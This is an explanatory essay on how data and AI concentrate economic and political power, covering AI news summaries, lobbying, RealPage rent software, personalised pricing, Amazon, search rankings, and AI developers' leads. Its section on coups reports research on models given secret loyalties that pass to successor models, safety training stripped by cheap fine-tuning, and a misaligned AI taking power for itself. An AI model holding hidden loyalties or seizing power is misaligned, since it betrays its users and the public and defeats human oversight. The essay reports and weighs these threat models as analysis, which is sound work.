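Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI firms to become gatekeepers of public debate as their systems take over searching, summarising and selecting news. Readers can scroll down the list that a search engine orders, but a summary leaves things out and a chatbot may give a single answer with no list. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 Americans' browsing in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of searches that had one.

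In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson found that ranking search results to favour one candidate shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. Most participants in the first experiments were Americans judging Australian politicians they had never heard of, so the effect would probably be smaller for familiar candidates. Facebook ran a more realistic test on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections. A message encouraging people to vote, with pictures of friends who had done so, led to about 340,000 extra votes. Facebook showed the message to people of all parties, but it could technically have shown it only to supporters of one.

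Experiments that only remove a social media algorithm can miss the influence it has already had. In 2020, researchers replaced the algorithm that ranks Facebook and Instagram posts with a chronological feed for three months, and users' political attitudes hardly changed. An experiment on X, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, helps to explain why. Turning X's algorithm off also had little effect, but people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues. They had started to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off.

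### Getting the news from an assistant

The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week. Use can be higher when people have a decision to make. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of eligible voters asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In their trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot improved political knowledge as much as searching the web did.

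In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%. The study tested free versions from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. An answer can also teach a reader several true things and still have a significant problem, such as attributing one of them to the wrong newspaper.

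Better accuracy wouldn't remove a gatekeeper's power, because an accurate assistant can still mislead through what it selects. In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 questions about the news to four AI tools. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian*, which has a licensing deal with its developer, in nearly 60% of its answers, but never cited the BBC, which had blocked its software. Readers may not have noticed that the deal and the block affected which sources they were shown.

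How much power this gives any one firm depends on whether people use several assistants. If one assistant dominated, everybody would share its mistakes, and a larger electorate would no longer correct them, as in the voting example with the shared false story. Competition reduces that danger unless rival assistants all draw on the same few newspapers. The number of newspapers may also fall as they lose visitors. According to figures that the Reuters Institute published in January 2026, Google searches sent about a third fewer visitors to news sites than a year earlier.

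### Whether money already decides policy

Firms with an advantage in data can also spend their profits on lobbying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) as evidence that lobbying works. Gilens and Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 with the views of people on middle incomes, affluent people (at the 90th percentile of income), and organised interest groups. Once they controlled for the views of the other two groups, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference. A change had a 45% chance of being adopted if 80% of the affluent group supported it, and an 18% chance if only 20% did.

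Critics replied that the middle and the affluent usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group influences policy. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the original model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes and might fail to detect ordinary citizens' influence even if it were substantial.

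Gilens answered that people can agree with the affluent without having influence, because those who only happen to agree lose out whenever the affluent change their minds. That is right, but it makes the size of the problem hard to measure from past votes. The 90th percentile is also a poor stand-in for the owners of a large technology firm, since it includes many dentists and head teachers. The results for interest groups are more relevant to such firms. Gilens and Page found that these groups had substantial influence of their own, and that business groups' positions often differed from what average citizens wanted.

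## Whether data-rich firms gain power over prices and rivals

Pooled data can help a firm earn more money, which it can use to lobby. The data may improve its products, but they may also let it charge customers more or take sales from rivals that know less. The best-documented example of possible harm to customers comes from American rental housing, where competing landlords gave their private records to the same company.

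### How RealPage linked landlords' rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), its main products collected rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies from the systems landlords use to run their buildings. RealPage used such records to train models that predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat and how likely an existing tenant is to renew. The software combined these predictions with other data to recommend rents for each building, which the manager could accept or reject.

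In the slides *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) report that RealPage says a building's own records determine whether its rent should go up or down, and pooled records help determine by how much. That amount matters a great deal to tenants. A manager can look up a competitor's advertised rents, but not the discounts its tenants negotiated or how many of them renewed. If tenants nearby are accepting increases of 6%, software with access to their leases can recommend a larger increase in the next building too, without the managers having to speak to each other.

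Rent-setting software that pools landlords' data could simply help each landlord predict demand. The more serious worry is that it recommends the rents that are most profitable for its users as a group. Suppose a building has 100 flats and earns $1,000 a month from each after running costs. If a $40 rise would drive away five tenants, the landlord would gain $3,800 from the other 95 and lose $5,000, so a landlord acting alone would leave the rent unchanged. But if three of the five would move to a nearby building that uses the same software and earns the same from each flat, that building would gain $3,000. The two landlords together would then be $1,800 a month better off, so software acting for both would raise the rent.

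The Justice Department alleged that some rules in RealPage's software pushed rents above competitive levels, and that landlords discussed pricing at meetings the company organised. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2024) relays the allegation that rejecting the software's recommendations could be tedious because managers had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan.

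### Better forecasts or less competition?

Calder-Wang and Kim tested both explanations with data on apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. The two explanations make different predictions about how these buildings should compare with similar ones nearby:

| What the software does | Rents | Occupancy |
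|---|---|---|
| Responds faster to demand, in a slump | Lower | Higher |
| Responds faster to demand, in a boom | Higher | Lower |
| Coordinates its users' rents | The same or higher | Lower |

From 2008 to 2010, during the recession, buildings with the software charged less and had fewer empty flats. This is good evidence that the software made landlords respond faster to demand, and tenants benefited at the time. In the recovery, the same buildings charged more and had more empty flats, which fits either explanation.

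Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Faster responses alone wouldn't produce that combination, but higher local costs might. So the economists estimated how renters in ten cities choose between flats, and tested whether landlords set rents as if to maximise their own profits or their combined profits. Before RealPage bought its main rival in 2017, rents among users of the same program were more consistent with maximising combined profits. The economists found no clear sign of coordination between users of different programs.

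Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each flat in 2019, or about $1.3 billion a year across the 4.2 million flats that used the software. Slides they presented six days after the paper's date put the monthly figure at $53, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The Council of Economic Advisers had earlier estimated $70 a month, or 4% of rent. This doesn't independently confirm that landlords coordinated, because the Council assumed that they did and relied on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's research. According to the Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), a typical building that raised its rent by 1% would lose about 4.8% of its demand if it acted alone, but only 1.9% if all buildings did the same.

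Work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, described in an article on PYMNTS, gives a reason to expect a small effect. Apartment buildings are usually nearly full, so they have little room for tenants who leave a competitor. In the earlier example, if the nearby building had only one empty flat, the two landlords would lose $200 from the rent increase instead of gaining $1,800. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), raises the possibility that landlords who know more charge different rents even if each still competes for tenants. It proposes a way to separate this effect from collusion.

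### What the settlements changed

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025).

Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage can't use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. It can still train its models on such data if the data are at least twelve months old and don't come from current leases, but the models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state. Any cap on how far a recommendation can rise in a day must apply equally to falls, and managers must be free to reject recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*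 that they could carry on mostly as before.

These limits on private data may not be enough to end coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim's test also pointed to coordination among users of LRO, a rival program that RealPage bought and that relied on data landlords entered themselves. The evidence was stronger for RealPage's original software, so pooled private records may have made coordination easier, but a shared adviser could probably raise rents somewhat without such records.

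On 15 October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved settlements between renters and landlords worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The 41 landlords and managers who settled deny breaking the law, and the case against RealPage itself continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The settlements cover about seven years of rent, according to the official site run by Angeion Group. If coordination cost renters $25 a month on 4.2 million flats throughout that period, they lost about $9 billion, and the settlements return about 4% of it.

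North Carolina was still pursuing its own case in May, according to WSOC-TV. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* describes laws that California, New York and Connecticut have passed on shared pricing algorithms. In July 2026 New Jersey banned rent software that uses competitors' data, according to The Jersey Vindicator.

### A different price for each customer

RealPage's software used data about flats and the people who rented them, but a shop might go further and set a price for each customer. The evidence that firms could do this is stronger than the evidence that they often do. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission published early findings from documents demanded from firms that sell pricing tools. These firms had at least 250 clients, and their tools could use details such as a person's location, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets. But the staff relied mostly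 on hypothetical examples and didn't estimate how many people had paid a personalised price.

A 2018 study for the European Commission looked for personalized prices on 160 shopping sites. About three in five showed products in a different order to different people. Prices for identical products differed in only about 6% of comparisons, typically by less than 2%. Comparing listed prices would miss cases where a shop sets a high price for everyone and gives selected customers a coupon.

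An investigation in December 2025 found much larger differences at Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Nearly 400 volunteers in four cities put the same groceries in their baskets at the same time. IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) reports that 74% of items had more than one price, with gaps of up to 23%. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the investigation, estimated that this could cost a family $1,200 a year. Instacart replied that it had varied the prices at random and hadn't used personal data, and it soon ended the tests. If so, a family would get low prices as well as high ones, and the extra cost would probably be much smaller. But a firm also learns from random tests how people respond to prices, which it needs to know before it can personalise them well.

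In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a price experiment at ZipRecruiter, a site where businesses advertise jobs, to set a price for each type of business. They estimated that these prices would earn 19% more profit than the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a whole would be worse off because the others would pay so much more. Personal data can therefore give a firm power over its customers even when most of them pay less.

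Legislators restricting personalised pricing have mostly started with groceries. In April 2026 Maryland became the first state to restrict personalised food prices, with several exceptions for ordinary discounts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food-Sector Personalized Pricing Law*. Connecticut followed, then New Jersey, which was the first to let customers sue, as Skadden (2026) explains. Most of New Jersey's law takes effect in August 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New Jersey Enacts Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. New York City's council voted for a broader ban in November 2026, as Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill.

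New York State's legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing in June 2026 that covers most businesses, and the governor had until the end of the year to sign it. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026) shows how hard it is to ban harmful personalized prices without banning useful discounts. Under the bill, a supermarket could offer a coupon for something a family often buys, but couldn't cut the price of an item to persuade someone hesitating at the checkout. Grocers say they might end their loyalty schemes to avoid breaking the law, although they have an interest in making the ban look harmful.

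### When a marketplace competes with its sellers

Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells products itself. It can see what each seller earns and which products shoppers look at but don't buy. In 2020 the European Commission accused it of feeding sellers' private data into the systems its retail business used to choose products and set prices. Amazon disagreed, but in December 2022 it promised that for five years neither its staff nor its software would use such data to compete with sellers in the EU. It also agreed to show shoppers a second offer when it differed enough from the main one in price or delivery. The Commission closed the case without a fine. The Digital Markets Act now bans the largest platforms from using business customers' private data to compete with them.

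Journalists have found some direct evidence of copying. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had studied an independent seller's figures for a car-boot organiser before Amazon launched its own. A year later Reuters described internal documents from Amazon's business in India that set out a plan to copy popular products and promote the copies in search results. Amazon said that its rules forbade staff from using individual sellers' private data, and denied the allegations about India.

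These reports don't show how common copying is. In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu tracked 163,853 products from independent sellers. Within ten months, Amazon had begun selling about 3% of them itself. It tended to choose popular products with good reviews, and the sellers it competed with became less likely to keep offering those products, but shoppers often got cheaper delivery. Gregory Crawford and colleagues later studied Amazon's German site and concluded that Amazon's choices looked more like an attempt to attract shoppers than an attempt to take business from sellers.

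Neither study could establish whether Amazon used private data. Anyone can see which products have hundreds of good reviews, and supermarkets have long made their own versions of popular brands. Private data probably help Amazon most with new products, before their success is obvious to everyone. By taking some of the reward for these products, Amazon may discourage sellers from trying new ones at all.

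### How far a search engine can move clicks

A platform can also harm a seller by moving its product down the page. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites while giving its own service a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Such cases usually begin with a long argument about which market the firm is in and how much of it the firm controls.

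*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) instead measured Google's influence directly, using performative power, which is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. To calculate it, researchers choose a group of people or searches, a result to measure (such as clicks) and a set of possible changes to the algorithm, but they don't need to define a market.

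More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. It recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. When the extension swapped Google's first two results, the original top result lost 42% of its clicks. When it swapped the first and third, the original top result lost more than 50%. Moving the top result down and adding adverts or shopping boxes cut its clicks by 66%.

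Suppose the first result normally gets a click in 40 of every 100 searches. A loss of 42% would leave it with about 23, so Google's performative power over that result is at least 17 percentage points. It could be higher, because Google might be able to move more clicks by arranging the page differently.

The experiment gives strong evidence that a site's position in search results affects how many visitors it gets, even though 80 volunteers can't represent all Google users. But performative power differs from market power. Moving results had an even larger effect on Bing, although that estimate is less precise. Bing has far fewer users, so losing half its clicks there may barely affect a site that the same loss on Google could ruin. Regulators therefore still need to know how many people a platform reaches and whether those people would leave if its results got worse. When Allcott and colleagues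 reversed the order of Bing users' search results, few users left, which suggests that a search engine can demote some sites without losing many searchers.

### Why large firms have grown

If data gave large firms a major advantage across the economy, we would expect their share of sales to grow, and in the United States it has. The four largest retailers now make more than 40% of retail sales. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the share of American retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017.

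Several studies connect this trend to information technology. Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang found that firms that invested more in it grew larger, much more in sales than in staff. This makes sense because a chain can copy a good stock-ordering program to a thousand stores without hiring a thousand programmers. James Bessen found that large investments in software predicted later gains in market share. But successful firms can also afford more software. These studies also measured spending on technology, not how much data a firm held, and a firm may gain from better software even if its rivals have equally good data.

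A chain of shops, like the restaurants in Shapiro's example, can raise national concentration while giving local customers more choice. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have two independent shops that split local sales equally. A chain then opens a shop in every town and takes a third of sales, and later one independent shop in each town closes.

| | Before the chain | Chain opens everywhere | One independent closes in each town |
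|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shop's share in each town | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Four largest firms' share nationally | 20% | 43% | 65% |

In the last column, each town has two shops again, but the national figure has more than tripled. According to research by Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new places.

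Economists disagree about whether local concentration rose along with national concentration. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that it fell. Smith and Ocampo found that it rose, using census records of what each store sold. Because these records let them treat Walmart as a competitor of both toy shops and grocers, their finding is probably the better guide for retail. An owner whose shop closes because of a chain may also lose power, even if customers still have a choice.

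Other explanations for rising concentration include mergers, weaker antitrust enforcement and international competition that favours the most productive firms. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest American companies' share of corporate assets has been rising since the 1930s, long before customer databases existed. The rise was stronger in industries that spent more on research and technology, so databases may have continued an older trend towards large-scale production.

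### When investors have more to read

Large firms may benefit from data even if they never analyse any themselves. In *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* (2018), Juliane Begenau, Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp argue that investors' use of computers to analyse data has made it cheaper for large firms to raise money. Large firms do more business and usually have longer histories, so investors have more records to study.

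Suppose a large retailer produces 100 useful records a day and a small one produces ten. If analysts can read only ten records a day, they can learn as much about one firm as the other. Once computers can read 100, investors can predict the large firm's profits more accurately, so they face less risk and accept a lower return. If the large firm's cost of raising money falls from 8% to 6%, it can profitably open a store that will earn 7%. The small firm still pays 8%, so it can't. The new store then produces more records, which may lower the large firm's costs further.

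This advantage differs from Amazon's or RealPage's because the large firm doesn't have to know anything its rivals don't. Forcing the firm to share customer data would therefore do little to remove the advantage. The argument comes from a model, so it doesn't establish how much of large firms' growth is due to cheaper financing. It also applies less to small firms that leave detailed records elsewhere. A lender that can see a small shop's daily card payments may know enough to offer it a cheap loan, as some payment companies and online marketplaces already do.

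## What advanced AI changes

A landlord with RealPage's software still needs staff to show people round flats, and a president who can open every agency's files still needs officials to act on them. People who run large organisations have always depended on others for knowledge, judgement and carrying out orders, and AI could reduce all three needs.

| What the centre needs | A case where it depended on people | How AI could supply it |
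|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Chinese planners based grain quotas on old harvest reports | Read satellite images, messages and records directly |
| Judgement | A Walmart assistant manager decided what to salvage from her flooded store | Examine every case as it comes up, at headquarters or on the spot |
| Carrying out orders | Commanders in Leipzig held back their men in October 1989 | Run surveillance, administration and armed drones |

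Hayek's argument against central planning was mainly about knowledge, and parts of it still hold with advanced AI. No model can look up what customers would pay for something that nobody has sold yet. But even if central planners always decide badly, their mistakes hurt a ruler mainly when soldiers, officials or taxpayers stop cooperating. Mao kept power through a famine because the party and the army kept obeying him. A ruler with obedient machines could make mistakes on that scale while depending less on a party or an army.

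### A coup with few accomplices

An illegal plot can fail if a single participant exposes it. Suppose a ruler needs 50 officers, and each has a 2% chance of telling a judge or a newspaper, independently of the others. The chance that nobody tells is 36%. If obedient AI systems replace 45 of the officers, the chance that nobody tells rises to 90%.

Reluctant soldiers have recently stopped such attempts. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The soldiers moved slowly, and a special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law.

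*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put his orders above the law, perhaps citing a foreign threat. Someone at an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its customers but would help him if he tried to seize power. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might buy systems that were already loyal to him. A few people with exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's could also use thousands of copies of it to plan, hack and persuade.

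Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, whoever asks. They also want auditors to search models for secret loyalties, and armies to buy from several developers so that no one can control all of an army's AI systems through a secret loyalty in one developer's models.

Software can't guard a parliament, but plotters rarely have to defeat a whole army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups succeed when the plotters convince other soldiers that they have already won. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that the plotter also has to trust the AI. A plotter with few people involved can't easily keep it under control, so a misaligned system (one with aims its makers didn't intend) could take power for itself. This risk makes a reckless plotter more dangerous, though it might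 put off a careful one.

AI could also make coups harder. If a model reliably refuses illegal orders, all 45 artificial officers will refuse, because they are copies of that model, and they have no families for anyone to threaten. But whoever controls the model can retrain it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A model's refusal therefore protects the public only if no single person can alter the model without others noticing.

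### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. US consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Firms lose customers if they ignore what people want, and lose staff if they treat their workers badly enough.

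If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and so does this influence. Firms that insist on human oversight may lose business to faster rivals, so even managers who dislike the change will have to go along. Kulveit and colleagues think people might still live well on dividends or state payments while deciding less and less. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities in a booming economy.

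Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply laws. If AI companies paid most of the tax and AI systems did most of the work, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and even to explain existing law.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when voters use the state to correct the economy, they move the problem into politics. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can afford food again, but they depend on the government for that income and it no longer depends on them for taxes. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying against the tax.

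This argument describes a mechanism but doesn't establish how fast it would work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Pensioners are also a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies try hard to please them because they vote. But pensioners live among people whose work the state still needs, including the officials who count the votes. Their influence is good evidence that votes can protect people who don't work, but weaker evidence that votes would be enough if hardly anyone worked.

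### Living off AI as some states live off oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future in which AI takes people's jobs with states that live off oil. Governments and companies have selfish reasons to look after ordinary people, who bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Suppose that schooling a child costs a state £100,000 and brings in £150,000 in extra taxes later. A government that cares only about revenue will pay for the schooling. If AI takes the jobs and the extra taxes fall to £20,000, that government will pay only if parents can vote it out or rebel.

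Oil-rich autocracies can differ in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine, who cite their research, expect AI to weaken such threats through surveillance and drones, and think autocracies with AI that replaces workers would neglect their people.

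Norway did well without any such threat. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Some researchers doubt that oil does this damage, and a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong rejected the standard account of it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. If they are right, countries with poor institutions may just be more likely to come to depend on oil. Either way, the evidence suggests that the institutions a country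 has before the money arrives matter more than where the money comes from. But oil states still needed human soldiers and clerks, so their record can't show how well institutions would hold up in a state that needed neither.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and the general risk of power centralisation came out among the five most severe of 24. Even assuming practical precautions, the experts gave it a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide, so we can't tell from the figure which of these they feared. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

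### What keeps an AI developer ahead

These dangers would be greater if one developer had much better AI than the rest. A chatbot company learns from its users much as a search engine does, by recording which answers they accept, which they ask it to redo and where a task goes wrong. If such records determined which company had the best AI, the company with the most users would keep pulling ahead.

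Several AI developers have done well without a large stock of users' chats to train on. When xAI launched in 2023, it had no chatbot users, while ChatGPT had about 100 million a week by that November. The next year xAI built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 led the rankings of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic was already a leading developer by 2025, though until then it generally hadn't trained on consumers' chats. Meta, whose apps had billions of users, fell behind in 2025 and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join.

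These examples suggest that chips and skilled staff can make up for a shortage of conversations. They don't prove that conversations are worthless, because xAI could also train on posts from the social network X, and tests of models often resemble exams more than everyday requests. Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats in August 2025.

User records matter least where software can check an answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1-Zero model largely by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. A program can't as easily check whether a letter will persuade a supplier to cut its prices, but a company's files may show what happened after similar letters. Workplace records could therefore be more valuable than chatbot conversations. AI developers' standard business contracts usually bar training on customers'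 files by default, so banks and hospitals may keep much of this advantage.

Computing power can give a longer lead. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival with less computing power would then match today's leading model after

8 × log₂(leader's computing power / rival's computing power)

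months, if it learned of new methods as quickly as everyone else.

| Rival's computing power compared with the leader's | Months to match today's leading model |
|---|---|
| Half | 8 |
| One-tenth | 27 |
| One-hundredth | 53 |

The leader would have advanced further by then. The halving time could be from 5 to 14 months, and the estimate covers a period that ended in 2023.

Progress has since sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up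 to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

This creates a feedback loop like the one Prüfer and Schottmüller described for user data, except that better models now speed up research directly. If a leader starts three months ahead and then does research twice as fast as its rival, after a year it will be 15 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. But a rival can buy access to any model the leader sells, so the leader gains a research advantage only from models it keeps to itself or from having more chips to run models on.

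### How soon rivals catch up

A rival can also copy some of the leader's progress through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek tested this in its 2025 paper on R1. A medium-sized model trained by trial and error solved 47% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest, while the same base model trained on R1's worked answers solved 73%.

Distillation doesn't always transfer so much capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but gained little accuracy on tasks those answers didn't cover. A rival needs a capable model to start from and plenty of examples of the skill it wants to copy.

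In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

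American officials have a reason to emphasise copying, and people close to the Chinese firms have a reason to play it down. One test of who is right is what happens when American developers block the accounts involved. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese models' progress, those models should soon fall further behind.

Chinese companies also publish many of the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have copies, so each release permanently expands what outsiders can do. Running one can still be expensive. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, and storing them at one byte each would take nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece.

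Developers who stay only a few months behind the leaders can still fall further behind in capability. If the leaders improve twice as fast as before, a three-month lag represents as much progress as a six-month lag used to. Developers may also stop publishing their best models. In July 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who had been a prominent advocate of open models, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released.

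### What only the developer knows

Public comparisons also leave out models that the leaders haven't released. METR learned of three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate that its progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR's figure from the same kind of benchmark data was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included new models that the public couldn't see.

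A developer therefore has an information advantage over its rivals, its regulators and the public. It knows how capable the next model is and how soon others will have to deal with it. It can also choose what to disclose, much as the Chinese prefecture chose which complaints to pass on. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR (2026) also found that the section on automated research in the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

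METR had more than 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable if one fears a race, but a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence.

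An outside evaluator with access can narrow the information gap without publishing everything. Under a separate arrangement announced in October, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. But Anthropic chose its evaluator and agreed to this access voluntarily.

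State laws are starting to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

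California also requires developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This covers more than products on sale, but the summaries go to officials, and developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish. A developer could probably comply with these laws and still hide from the public that its research had doubled in speed. The Illinois audits may help most, if the auditors see unreleased models and don't depend on the developer for future work.

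### Agents that bargain for individuals

AI might also give ordinary people more bargaining power. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts by paying one another if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose opening late would earn a café £600 a month but cost each of 40 neighbours sleep they value at £10. The café could pay them £400 in total and still gain. But if each negotiation costs £8 in time and trouble, the total rises to £720, more than the café would earn, so there is no deal. If AI agents cut that to 10p per negotiation, the total is £404, and the café can compensate everyone and keep £196.

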